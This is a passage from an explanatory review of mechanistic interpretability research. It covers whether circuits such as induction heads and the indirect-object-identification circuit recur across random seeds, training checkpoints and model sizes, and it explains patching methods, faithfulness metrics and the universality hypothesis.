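# Stability of Neural Network Circuits Across Random Seeds, Training Checkpoints and Model Scale

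## What circuits are and what it means for them to be stable

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's internal parts, and the connections between them, that accounts for most of the network's performance on one narrow task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have described circuits for completing a sentence with the right name and for making a verb agree with its subject. They usually studied one network at the end of one training run. But training starts from random numbers, so a second run of the same design ends with different weights. A later snapshot of the same network also has different weights, and a larger network has more parts. Whether the circuit would still be there in any of these cases has to be tested, and the answer depends on whether "the circuit" means the particular parts, the jobs they do, or the procedure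 those jobs add up to.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it through attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give each earlier position (how much it "attends" to that position) and brings over a weighted mix of the information there. An MLP layer computes something new from the vector at each position separately. At the last position, the network turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

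The parts communicate by addition, so the input to each part is the sum of all earlier parts' outputs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into a later node. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a widely studied model from 2019. A circuit is the smallest subgraph that reproduces the network's behaviour on the task by itself.

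### Patching one pair of prompts

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) pair this prompt with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, so the right continuation is "John". They measure the model's behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive on the original prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

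Activation patching locates the parts of the network that this difference depends on. The experimenter runs the network on the corrupted prompt and saves the output of every part. The experimenter then runs it on the clean prompt, replaces the output of one head with its saved value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures the logit difference at the end. Suppose the difference drops from 3 to 1. The head was then carrying information about who gave the drink, because the prompts differ only in the giver's name. If the difference stays at 3, either the head did not matter here or some other part made up for the loss. The swap has no effect at positions before the giver's name, because attention in these models cannot use later positions and the prompts are identical up to that point. The experimenter can also patch a single edge, so that one later part receives the corrupted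 value and all the others still receive the clean one.

The choice of twin, or corrupted input, matters a lot. Hanna and colleagues corrupt this kind of sentence by replacing the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which makes John and Mary about equally likely instead of reversing the preference. In *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the corrupted input largely defines the task. Replacing a name with a random one makes the task preferring the right name to a random name, which differs from just producing the right name. Two studies that report different circuits for what they call the same task may therefore have studied different tasks.

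Patching is one form of ablation, which means removing a part's contribution. An experimenter can also replace the part's output with zero or with its average over many prompts. Hanna and colleagues note that zeros are risky because they may be unlike anything the network normally produces and can break it even when the part is unimportant. They consider averages a reasonable alternative to patching.

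To test a whole circuit, the experimenter corrupts everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. The input to each node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where the sum runs over the edges into $v$, $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. With every $i_e$ at 1 this is the ordinary clean run, and with every $i_e$ at 0 it is the corrupted one. Faithfulness places the result between those two ends:

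$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the full network's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the circuit's score. If $b$ is 3, $b'$ is −3 and the circuit alone scores 2, its faithfulness is 5/6, or about 0.83. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that achieves at least 80% of the full network's performance, starting with circuits that have at most 5% of the edges.

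A score above 1 is possible because some parts of the network push towards the wrong answer, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the full network. Mueller and colleagues think researchers have used one word for two aims, and they propose a separate measure for each. The first rewards circuits that perform well. The second penalises any difference in performance between the circuit and the network, whether the circuit does better or worse, and is the better guide when the aim is to explain the full algorithm. Both average over many circuit sizes, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. The organisers of a community competition have since adopted both measures (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

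A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation procedure often shift the score significantly. Anyone comparing circuits between networks has to use the same procedure for each, or differences in method will affect the comparison.

### Scoring every edge at once

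Patching edges one at a time is slow. A network with as many edges as GPT-2 small needs over 32,000 patched runs for a single prompt pair, and about five million to cover 154 snapshots of its training. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues developed from an idea of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, replaces those runs with an estimate. Let $L$ be the loss, in this case the logit difference with its sign reversed, and $s$ the clean prompt. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

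$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

The first factor is the change that patching would make to the signal along the edge. The second is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the input to $v$. Their product is a first-order estimate of how much patching the edge would raise the loss. One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores, usually by absolute value, so that edges that hurt the right answer can be included too.

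EAP's estimates are rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated fairly weakly with the true patching effects ($R^2$ = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC, an automated method that does the actual patching, at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

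A subtler fault is that the gradient can be flat at the clean prompt even though the loss changes a good deal on the way to the corrupted one. EAP then gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG (the letters stand for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\Big)$$

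where $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors into which the network first turns the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $n$ is the number of blends. Five are enough in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits were as faithful as the EAP circuits or more so. Yet both methods agreed closely with the reference circuits on which nodes to include. This matters for any comparison between networks: a high overlap in parts does not guarantee that two circuits reproduce behaviour equally well.

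These estimates are still nearly the standard tool. Gradient-based scoring was among the best approaches on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used EAP and a version of EAP-IG as its two baselines, and its own method differs from them only in how it computes the gradient.

### Seed, checkpoint and scale

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a network by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. The three changes that bear on stability affect different parts of this description. A new random seed changes the initial parameters and often the order of the data. A new scale changes the architecture. A new checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the weights from another point in the same run, changes only how much of the data the network has seen.

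The numbering of attention heads complicates comparisons across seeds. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so head 3.1 is head 1 in layer 3. The layer number is meaningful because layer 4's input includes layer 3's output, but the head number is arbitrary. All the heads in a layer receive the same vector, and the layer adds their outputs, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping heads 1 and 7, along with their weights, leaves the network's computation unchanged. A layer with twelve heads has 12! orderings, about 479 million, and nothing in training favours one over another. Trott concludes that there is no reason to expect head 3.1 to do the same job in two runs. If it copies names in one run but not in another, that is not evidence of instability.

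Within one training run, head numbers are comparable across checkpoints because each head keeps its number as it trains. Between models of different sizes, even layer numbers don't correspond, so researchers use relative depth instead, such as "halfway up".

This kind of work needs networks released with more than their final weights. The main resource is Pythia, a suite of language models from the research group EleutherAI. Tigges and colleagues use Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each comes with 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens, for a total of 300 billion. Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits begin to form between roughly 2 and 10 billion tokens, but only four checkpoints, steps 1,000 to 4,000, fall in that range.

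Four of the smaller Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, also come with nine random seeds each, so researchers can separate the effect of chance from the effect of size. Trott also suggests OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Tigges and colleagues left out an earlier OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time. Most other models come with neither seeds nor checkpoints. Trott acknowledges this limit and adds a worse one: companies and laboratories build models for their own purposes, so existing networks are not a representative sample of possible ones.

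### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that circuits recur predates all of these suites. In *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of understandable features, such as curve detectors, and the second was that the weights between features form circuits. The third, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

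"Zoom In" supports universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, with examples from four image networks of different design. Curve detectors appeared in all four, as did detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal. Earlier work had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated, but such neurons may detect different features, since a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would also correlate. To establish universality, researchers would have to characterize several features, find them in many networks, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them each time. According to the paper, if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few socially important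 models to study and hope that these stop changing every year.

Because results can fall between those two outcomes, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that networks learn common principles but implement them in features and circuits that are somewhat arbitrary. The paper's experiments, on networks trained to multiply elements of mathematical groups, favoured the weak form. Under strong universality, a researcher who has worked out the circuits in one network knows which circuits similarly trained networks contain, whereas under weak universality the researcher knows which principles to look for but must still find how each network implements them.

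### What counts as the same circuit

Two networks that complete the John and Mary prompt can be similar at three levels. They may share components, which means the same heads for checkpoints of one run but can only mean heads at a similar depth for separate runs. They may share roles, so that each has a head that copies a name to the end of the sentence, wherever that head sits. Or they may share an algorithm, in which both identify the repeated name, suppress it and output the other. A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at the others. A head can stop performing its role as training continues, and two networks can contain the same kinds of head but connect them differently. Two networks can also follow the same overall procedure even though one uses a single head for work that the other divides between two.

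Trott draws finer distinctions, proposing five axes of correspondence between networks. They are similar to the ways neuroscientists compare cells across animals, by what the cells do, which genes they express, when they fire and what they connect to. Two well-known kinds of attention head can illustrate the axes. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one.

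A claim on the functional axis would be that both networks contain heads that do induction. On the developmental axis, which concerns timing, a claim might be that these heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in every run. A positional claim could be absolute (the heads are always in layer 3) or relative (they are always about halfway up the network). A relational claim is about how parts fit together, for example that the induction head always reads from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The configurational axis is the most abstract. A claim there would be that induction heads occupy the same region of weight space, which has one dimension for every weight, in each network.

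The role level is Trott's functional axis, and the component level is roughly his positional one. An algorithm needs both function and relation, since it consists of jobs and the order in which each job's output is passed to the next. None of the three levels corresponds to timing, which can vary independently of position. Trott measured previous-token heads and found that they appear at very similar times across training runs, but in much less consistent positions.

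Trott argues that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis for comparing circuits. He keeps the others because agreement along several axes makes it more credible that two circuits are really alike, and because a difference in when or where two circuits form is informative if it correlates with some other difference between the networks.

In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, the philosopher James Woodward (2006) calls a causal claim insensitive, or in his later vocabulary stable, to the extent that it would still hold if circumstances were different. A rock that hits a bottle breaks it in many settings. Suzy's scratching her nose can also cause a bottle to break if Billy has promised to throw a rock when she does, but that connection depends on the promise. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) defines a background circumstance as any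 state of affairs about which the cause and effect, as described, convey no explicit information. Seed, checkpoint and scale fit this definition because the statement that patching a certain head lowers the logit difference mentions none of them. That statement may hold under one seed and fail under the next. Stability comes in degrees and depends on how the claim is worded. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, a gene causes bungee-jumping only where there is somewhere to jump, but causes risk-taking nearly everywhere. Similarly, "Head 9.6 produces the name" and "some late head copies the name that occurs once" can both be true of the same network, but the second can remain true after a change of seed that makes the first false.

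### Does it matter whether circuits generalise?

Trott considers the objection that interpretability need only describe individual models. An engineer auditing a deployed system, for example, wants to know about that system. Trott agrees that generalisation wouldn't matter if the field aimed only to describe single cases. He replies that researchers aim at general claims, as their talk of universal circuits shows, and that the work becomes far more tractable if findings carry over. This reply is about what researchers want, so it need not persuade the engineer. But Tigges and colleagues point out that deployed models often go through further training or fine-tuning, while most circuit studies examine a model only at the end of pre-training. The engineer therefore still needs to know whether a circuit found earlier is present after the model has been updated.

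The other objection is that nobody needs to predict a circuit from an old network if software can find it in any new one within minutes. Trott answers that a theory of generalisation would still be valuable because it would describe what makes two networks alike, and a field with thousands of automatically mapped circuits would need such a vocabulary to make sense of them. The work of Tigges and colleagues also shows that automated search has limits. They used EAP-IG, which needs about as little computation as any available method, and still left Pythia's two largest models out of the circuit search to save computation. The search returned a list of scored edges, so they needed further patching experiments and a separate test for each kind of head to learn which heads did which job. They took those tests from earlier studies of other networks.

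## Induction heads and previous-token heads

Induction is a good first test of whether circuits recur, because the circuit needs only two kinds of head and is useful in almost any text. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a story, for example, "Dursley" is a good guess after the next "Mrs". Trott considers induction heads especially promising candidates for parts that generalise. Their function concerns tokens directly, and repeating what followed a token before is an obvious way to predict the next one, which is what models are trained to do.

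### How two heads complete a repeated pair

Suppose a text contains the pair [A][B] and, later, [A] again. To predict [B], a head at the second [A] has to attend to the earlier [B]. That is the right position because the token just before it is [A], and nothing about [B] itself shows this.

Where a head attends depends on a comparison of vectors. The head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and a key from the residual stream at each earlier position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys match the query. It also computes a value at each position, which is the information it carries over from there. In the first layer, the residual stream at [B] contains nothing about [A], so no key at that position can match a query for [A]. A transformer with one layer therefore cannot do induction. With two layers it can:

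1. At the first [B], a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends one position back and copies information about [A] into the residual stream. That position now holds both [B] and a tag meaning "the token before this was [A]".
2. At the second [A], an induction head in the later layer computes its query from the current token, so the query stands for [A].
3. The induction head computes its keys from the tags. The key at the first [B] also stands for [A], so the two match and the head attends there.
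4. The value at that position comes from the token itself. The head carries over [B] and raises its logit.

The previous-token head tags every position this way, so the procedure works for any [A] and [B], including pairs that never occurred in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe this procedure in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, having earlier worked it out from the weights of small models without MLP layers. They also saw evidence of a different procedure in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the second [A] to the first [A] and copies that token's position. The induction head then moves the position forward by one and attends to the token there, which is [B]. Both procedures end with a head that attends to [B] and copies it, but the earlier head does a different job in each.

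The usual test for induction heads does not distinguish the two procedures. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. Using random tokens rules out heads that have only learned which words tend to go together. If heads in two networks pass this test, they share a role, but a researcher also has to trace what their keys and queries depend on to show that they share an algorithm.

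### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training to test whether induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later text better by using earlier text. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some with attention only, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The full-scale models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's average loss at the 50th token of a passage and at the 500th. The difference is larger when the model gains more from context.

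In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. For the large models, that window is perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. Induction heads appeared in the same window, as did a visible bump in the training loss. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The final difference was about the same for a two-layer model and the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage.

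Induction heads recur across a thousandfold range of model sizes and appear at a similar point in training. Some of the small models were trained on a different dataset, made up only of books, and went through the same change. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results don't show whether the pattern holds across seeds. All models trained on a given dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, which may have helped align their timing.

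### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations and found that induction heads accounted for nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models. In small models with MLP layers, the ablations also reduced in-context learning, but some of that learning could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, so the team considered the evidence only suggestive that induction heads play a main role.

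Another experiment changed the architecture. If the previous-token head matters because it lets keys depend on the preceding token, a network that has this ability built in should not need the head. Olsson and colleagues replaced each key with a blend of the key at that position and the key one position earlier:

$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is a head's key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without the change. The experiment tests the two-head account of the algorithm because it supplies the step that a single layer lacks under that account.

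Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. The evidence for these models is mostly correlational, and they name a serious confound. The window may be when a network first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that change, and in a large model the others might together contribute more than induction heads do. The large models also had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so it is less surprising that two changes fall between the same pair of checkpoints. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes the ablation evidence as coming from the attention-only model.

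Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. A head in layer 7 helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose meaning should come next. Another matched made-up phrases to earlier phrases of the same type, and put about 65% of its attention on correct examples. Both passed the random-token test. These cases make it plausible that induction heads contribute to many kinds of in-context learning, but a few examples can't show how much of it they account for.

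### What an induction head needs in order to form

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) investigates why the change is sudden by training two-layer attention-only networks on a small artificial task. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and the network has to label a third character of the same kind as one of them. Labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the network can't rely on memorised labels and has to use the ones in the current sequence. At first it splits its guesses between the two labels and scores about 50%. Accuracy then rises abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads form.

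The network ended up with more induction heads than it needed. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest lowered the score by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. With only the strongest head, the network could score 98%, and it did about as well with only the other seven. Singh and colleagues warn that ablating one head at a time can therefore lead researchers to dismiss heads that do perform the function. The previous-token heads were also redundant. Three heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads on its own. The induction circuit in this network is thus a set of overlapping pairs of heads, and two researchers could each isolate a working pair with no head in common.

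Singh and colleagues also trained the network from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight. Every head learned the task, though more slowly than the full network, and the head that had become strongest in the full network learned fastest. They suggest that the heads may race to reduce the loss. If they are right, a new seed could change which head becomes strongest without changing whether the network learns the task. A race does not fully explain the results, however, because the remaining heads learned on their own in a different order from the one in which they emerged together.

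Their explanation for the suddenness starts from a toy problem in which three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ have to reach target values $a^*$, $b^*$ and $c^*$, and only their product counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The gradient for $a$ contains $b$ and $c$ as factors, so all three learn slowly while they are small. Each one speeds up the others as it grows, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau. If an experimenter fixes $b$ and $c$ at their targets, $a$ improves smoothly from the start.

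In the real network, Singh and colleagues fixed chosen steps of the induction procedure at their finished state from the start of training. When they supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern, the loss still plateaued and then dropped. When they also supplied the copying of that token, the drop took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. Further experiments of this kind identified three parts that the network learns fairly smoothly in isolation: the previous-token head, the matching of query to key, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

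The model learned matching more slowly when the data had more kinds of character, and learned copying more slowly when it had more labels. Either change delayed the induction heads. Because their timing depends on the data, we would expect it to vary less between runs that share a dataset than between runs that do not.

### Previous-token heads agree on time more than on place

Trott tested agreement between seeds directly, for the earlier half of the circuit. He examined previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads, in nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, so 36 networks in all. For each he used 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. He ran the networks on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and scored every head on every sentence:

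$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

$A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of head $h$'s attention at token $i$ that goes to the previous token, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1. To follow a network through training, Trott took the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint.

The resulting curves are very similar. In all four sizes, attention to the previous token began to rise near step 1,000, after about 2 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 networks. The average correlation between two networks' curves was 0.99 for networks of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. These correlations are a fairly lenient test, since any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same checkpoint will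 correlate strongly. The onset can be placed between steps 512 and 2,000, which is about as precise as Pythia's early checkpoints allow.

Model size made a small but consistent difference. In larger models, scores began rising earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Part of the difference in peak may come from measuring only the best head in each model. Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 14M has only 24, and the best of 384 is likely to score higher than the best of 24 even if the heads are no better on average. Larger models' curves also resembled those of other sizes more closely than smaller models' curves did.

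The layers containing these heads varied much more between networks. In Pythia 14M, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the middle layers tended only weakly to score highest, but scores clearly declined in later layers. When Trott divided each head's score by its attention to the current token, the findings on layer changed but those on timing did not. Results from other models suggest a similar spread. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) found that in each of three models, one head attended to the previous token far more than any other head did. That head was in layer 6 of a 12-layer GPT-2-style network, layer 3 of the 12-layer Pythia 160M, and layer 5 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M.

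Trott measured where heads attend but did not remove any to see what the network lost. A head can attend to the previous token without passing on anything that later layers use. His results therefore show that a behaviour recurs at a predictable time, which is necessary but not sufficient for the induction circuit to recur.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern in when and where heads develop, using a different task. They looked for heads that help a network disambiguate a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", by attending from the word back to the adjective. They checked all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 14M, and in all nine seeds the largest changes in this attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

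This replication is not fully independent. The adjective always came immediately before the noun, so any previous-token head would score well. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb" in the main version of Pythia 14M, one of its two leading heads attended to "of" and only the other still attended to the adjective. Removing the head that tracks the adjective hurt performance mainly early in training, while removing the one that tracks the previous token hurt it later. Rivière and Trott provisionally call this "passing the baton". The network keeps the ability while the head that contributes most to it changes, so a claim about a particular component at one checkpoint may fail at a later one.

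The ablations covered only the main releases of the 14M and 410M models. The effect was about 30 times smaller in the 410M model than in the 14M model, and it was absent in the best-performing layer. Like Trott's study, the replication across seeds covers behaviour and attention but includes no causal test in each seed.

### Removing the heads from billion-parameter models

Xu extended the causal test to model sizes that Olsson and colleagues had not ablated. The three models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any one token. Each test sequence contained 256 tokens, with a random pair [A][B] somewhere in the filler and [A] again at the end. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier position at least 50 times the attention that position would get if attention were spread evenly. Xu then set the induction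 heads' outputs to zero and counted how often the model's top prediction was still [B]. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Without induction heads | Without random heads | Without previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 heads) | 4.40% | 0.00% (8 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3 heads) | 2.20% | 0.00% (9 heads) |
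| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% (4 heads) | 1.30% | 0.30% (8 heads) |

As the two-head account predicts, removing three or four induction heads nearly eliminates the behaviour, and so does removing the previous-token heads they should depend on. This pattern appears in models with different designs and training data. Results on natural text point in the same direction. At points in web pages where the next token had already appeared, removing OLMoE's four induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

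The numbers behind the pattern are small, though. OLMo's correct answers fell from 20 to one out of 2,000 test sequences. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same loss of accuracy, which Xu attributes to other heads in those layers that do related work. The control is unstable in Pythia 1B. When Xu removed each of nine random sets of heads, matched to a larger group of induction heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, and Xu found no consistent explanation. Xu lists the same control figures for the previous-token heads as for the induction heads, although the groups differ in size, so it is unclear whether the previous-token heads have a properly matched control.

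The number of heads involved also varied between models. In OLMo, two heads accounted for nearly all of the effect, and in OLMoE, four did. In Pythia 1B, accuracy reached zero only after Xu had removed 11 heads, some of which mainly attended to the first token of the text. Xu also had to remove 11 heads from Pythia 410M, a smaller model, so the number of heads depends on more than model size.

Xu had only one seed of each of these models, but trained a much smaller one, with 51 million parameters, from six seeds. The training data mixed children's stories with passages that contain a secret code and later a prompt to recall it. In one seed, the model retrieved the code with four heads in the first layer. Removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. In the other five seeds, Xu's method identified heads in the last three of the eight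 layers.

The seeds may differ in algorithm as well as position. A head in the first layer has no earlier head to read from, so it can't be using the tags that a previous-token head writes. It may work without them, because the codes come from a fixed list of 512 tokens and a head could learn to attend to any of them. Heads in late layers could be doing genuine induction, though Xu did not trace what they read. Xu also reports that the four first-layer heads of one seed matter in another seed, and concludes that the two runs share them. That conclusion is doubtful because head numbers are arbitrary between runs, and for that seed Xu compared the result only with random heads from late layers. Any four first-layer heads might have had the same effect.

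### Later training and few-shot learning

Further training doesn't necessarily disturb induction heads once they have formed. Xu followed the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model as training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads met the threshold before and after the switch, giving a Jaccard similarity of 1.00 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). This is a mild test, because the second phase covered only about half a billion tokens and both collections were English web pages.

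Singh and colleagues chose their task partly because a 2023 paper by Singh and others found that in-context learning can emerge and then disappear with enough further training. They connect this disappearance to settings in which a network can solve a task in more than one way. Their own experiments deliberately use random labels, so the network can solve the task only by looking back at the context. They leave the cause of the disappearance to future work.

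Olsson and colleagues saw no such decline, and their measure stayed at about 0.4 nats to the end of training. They caution, however, that the mechanism behind a constant score may change. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so maintaining the same gap may require additional mechanisms. They therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the time of the jump than at the end of training.

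Researchers also disagree about how directly induction heads are involved in in-context learning. Trott cites *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* by Feucht and colleagues (2025) as contributions to this dispute. Part of the difficulty is that "in-context learning" has two meanings. Many researchers use it for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model completes another. Olsson and colleagues instead measured the general benefit of a longer context, and accepted that their score does not isolate any particular behaviour. Xu's ablations test only the copying of a token that has already appeared, which is narrower than either meaning. A head could be essential for copying in a large model and still contribute little to few-shot learning.

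## The indirect object identification circuit across checkpoints and model sizes

The circuit that completes the John and Mary prompt has more kinds of head than the two in an induction circuit, and they form a longer chain, so more can change during training or between model sizes. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "John gave a drink to Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first described the circuit, in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues later looked for it in Pythia models of several sizes, at checkpoints throughout training.

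### Seven kinds of head in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small does the task well. Over 100,000 generated sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A short procedure would be enough for this: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do something close to it:

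1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads reach the same result by another route. With help from previous-token heads, they attend to the token just after the first "John".
2. At the last token of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject, here John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this record. They write it into the residual stream, where it affects the queries of later heads.
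3. Name-mover heads, also at the last token, attend to names and copy whatever they attend to. The record steers them away from John, so they attend mostly to Mary and raise the logit of "Mary".

The team found these heads with path patching, which is like patching a single edge. It replaces one head's output only in the input to one chosen receiver and keeps the other heads at their original values. The replacement outputs came from sentences with three unrelated names, so they carried no information about a repeated name.

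Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They patched the direct path to the logits and found three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers. They then patched the path to the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads. Another round of patching led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

Finding a head this way shows that it matters but not what it does, so each role needed its own test. To check that name movers copy, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five tokens it raised most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. To test what record passes from step 1 to step 2, the researchers replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences in which the first mention of the subject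 was somewhere else. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect. The record therefore mainly marks a position in the sentence. This also means that the induction heads help to mark a name as repeated here instead of predicting the next token, which is the job researchers named them for.

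The two remaining kinds of head are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers attend to names as regular name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to, which on this task is usually the correct one. Backup name movers do little until the regular ones are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. The team suspects that this comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so favors networks that don't depend on any single part.

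The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. It also led to the correct prediction that sentences that also repeat Mary's name should confuse a model that relies on spotting repeated names. On such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. But the circuit, which later studies look for in other models, is a good but incomplete description of how GPT-2 small does the task. If it included everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should affect both equally. For some sets of heads, found by deliberate search, their logit differences then differed by as much as 3.09, when the model's normal logit difference is 3.56.

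### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues studied IOI along with three other tasks that earlier work had already examined in other models:

| Task | Example prompt | What the model should prefer | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary" over "John" | 70 |
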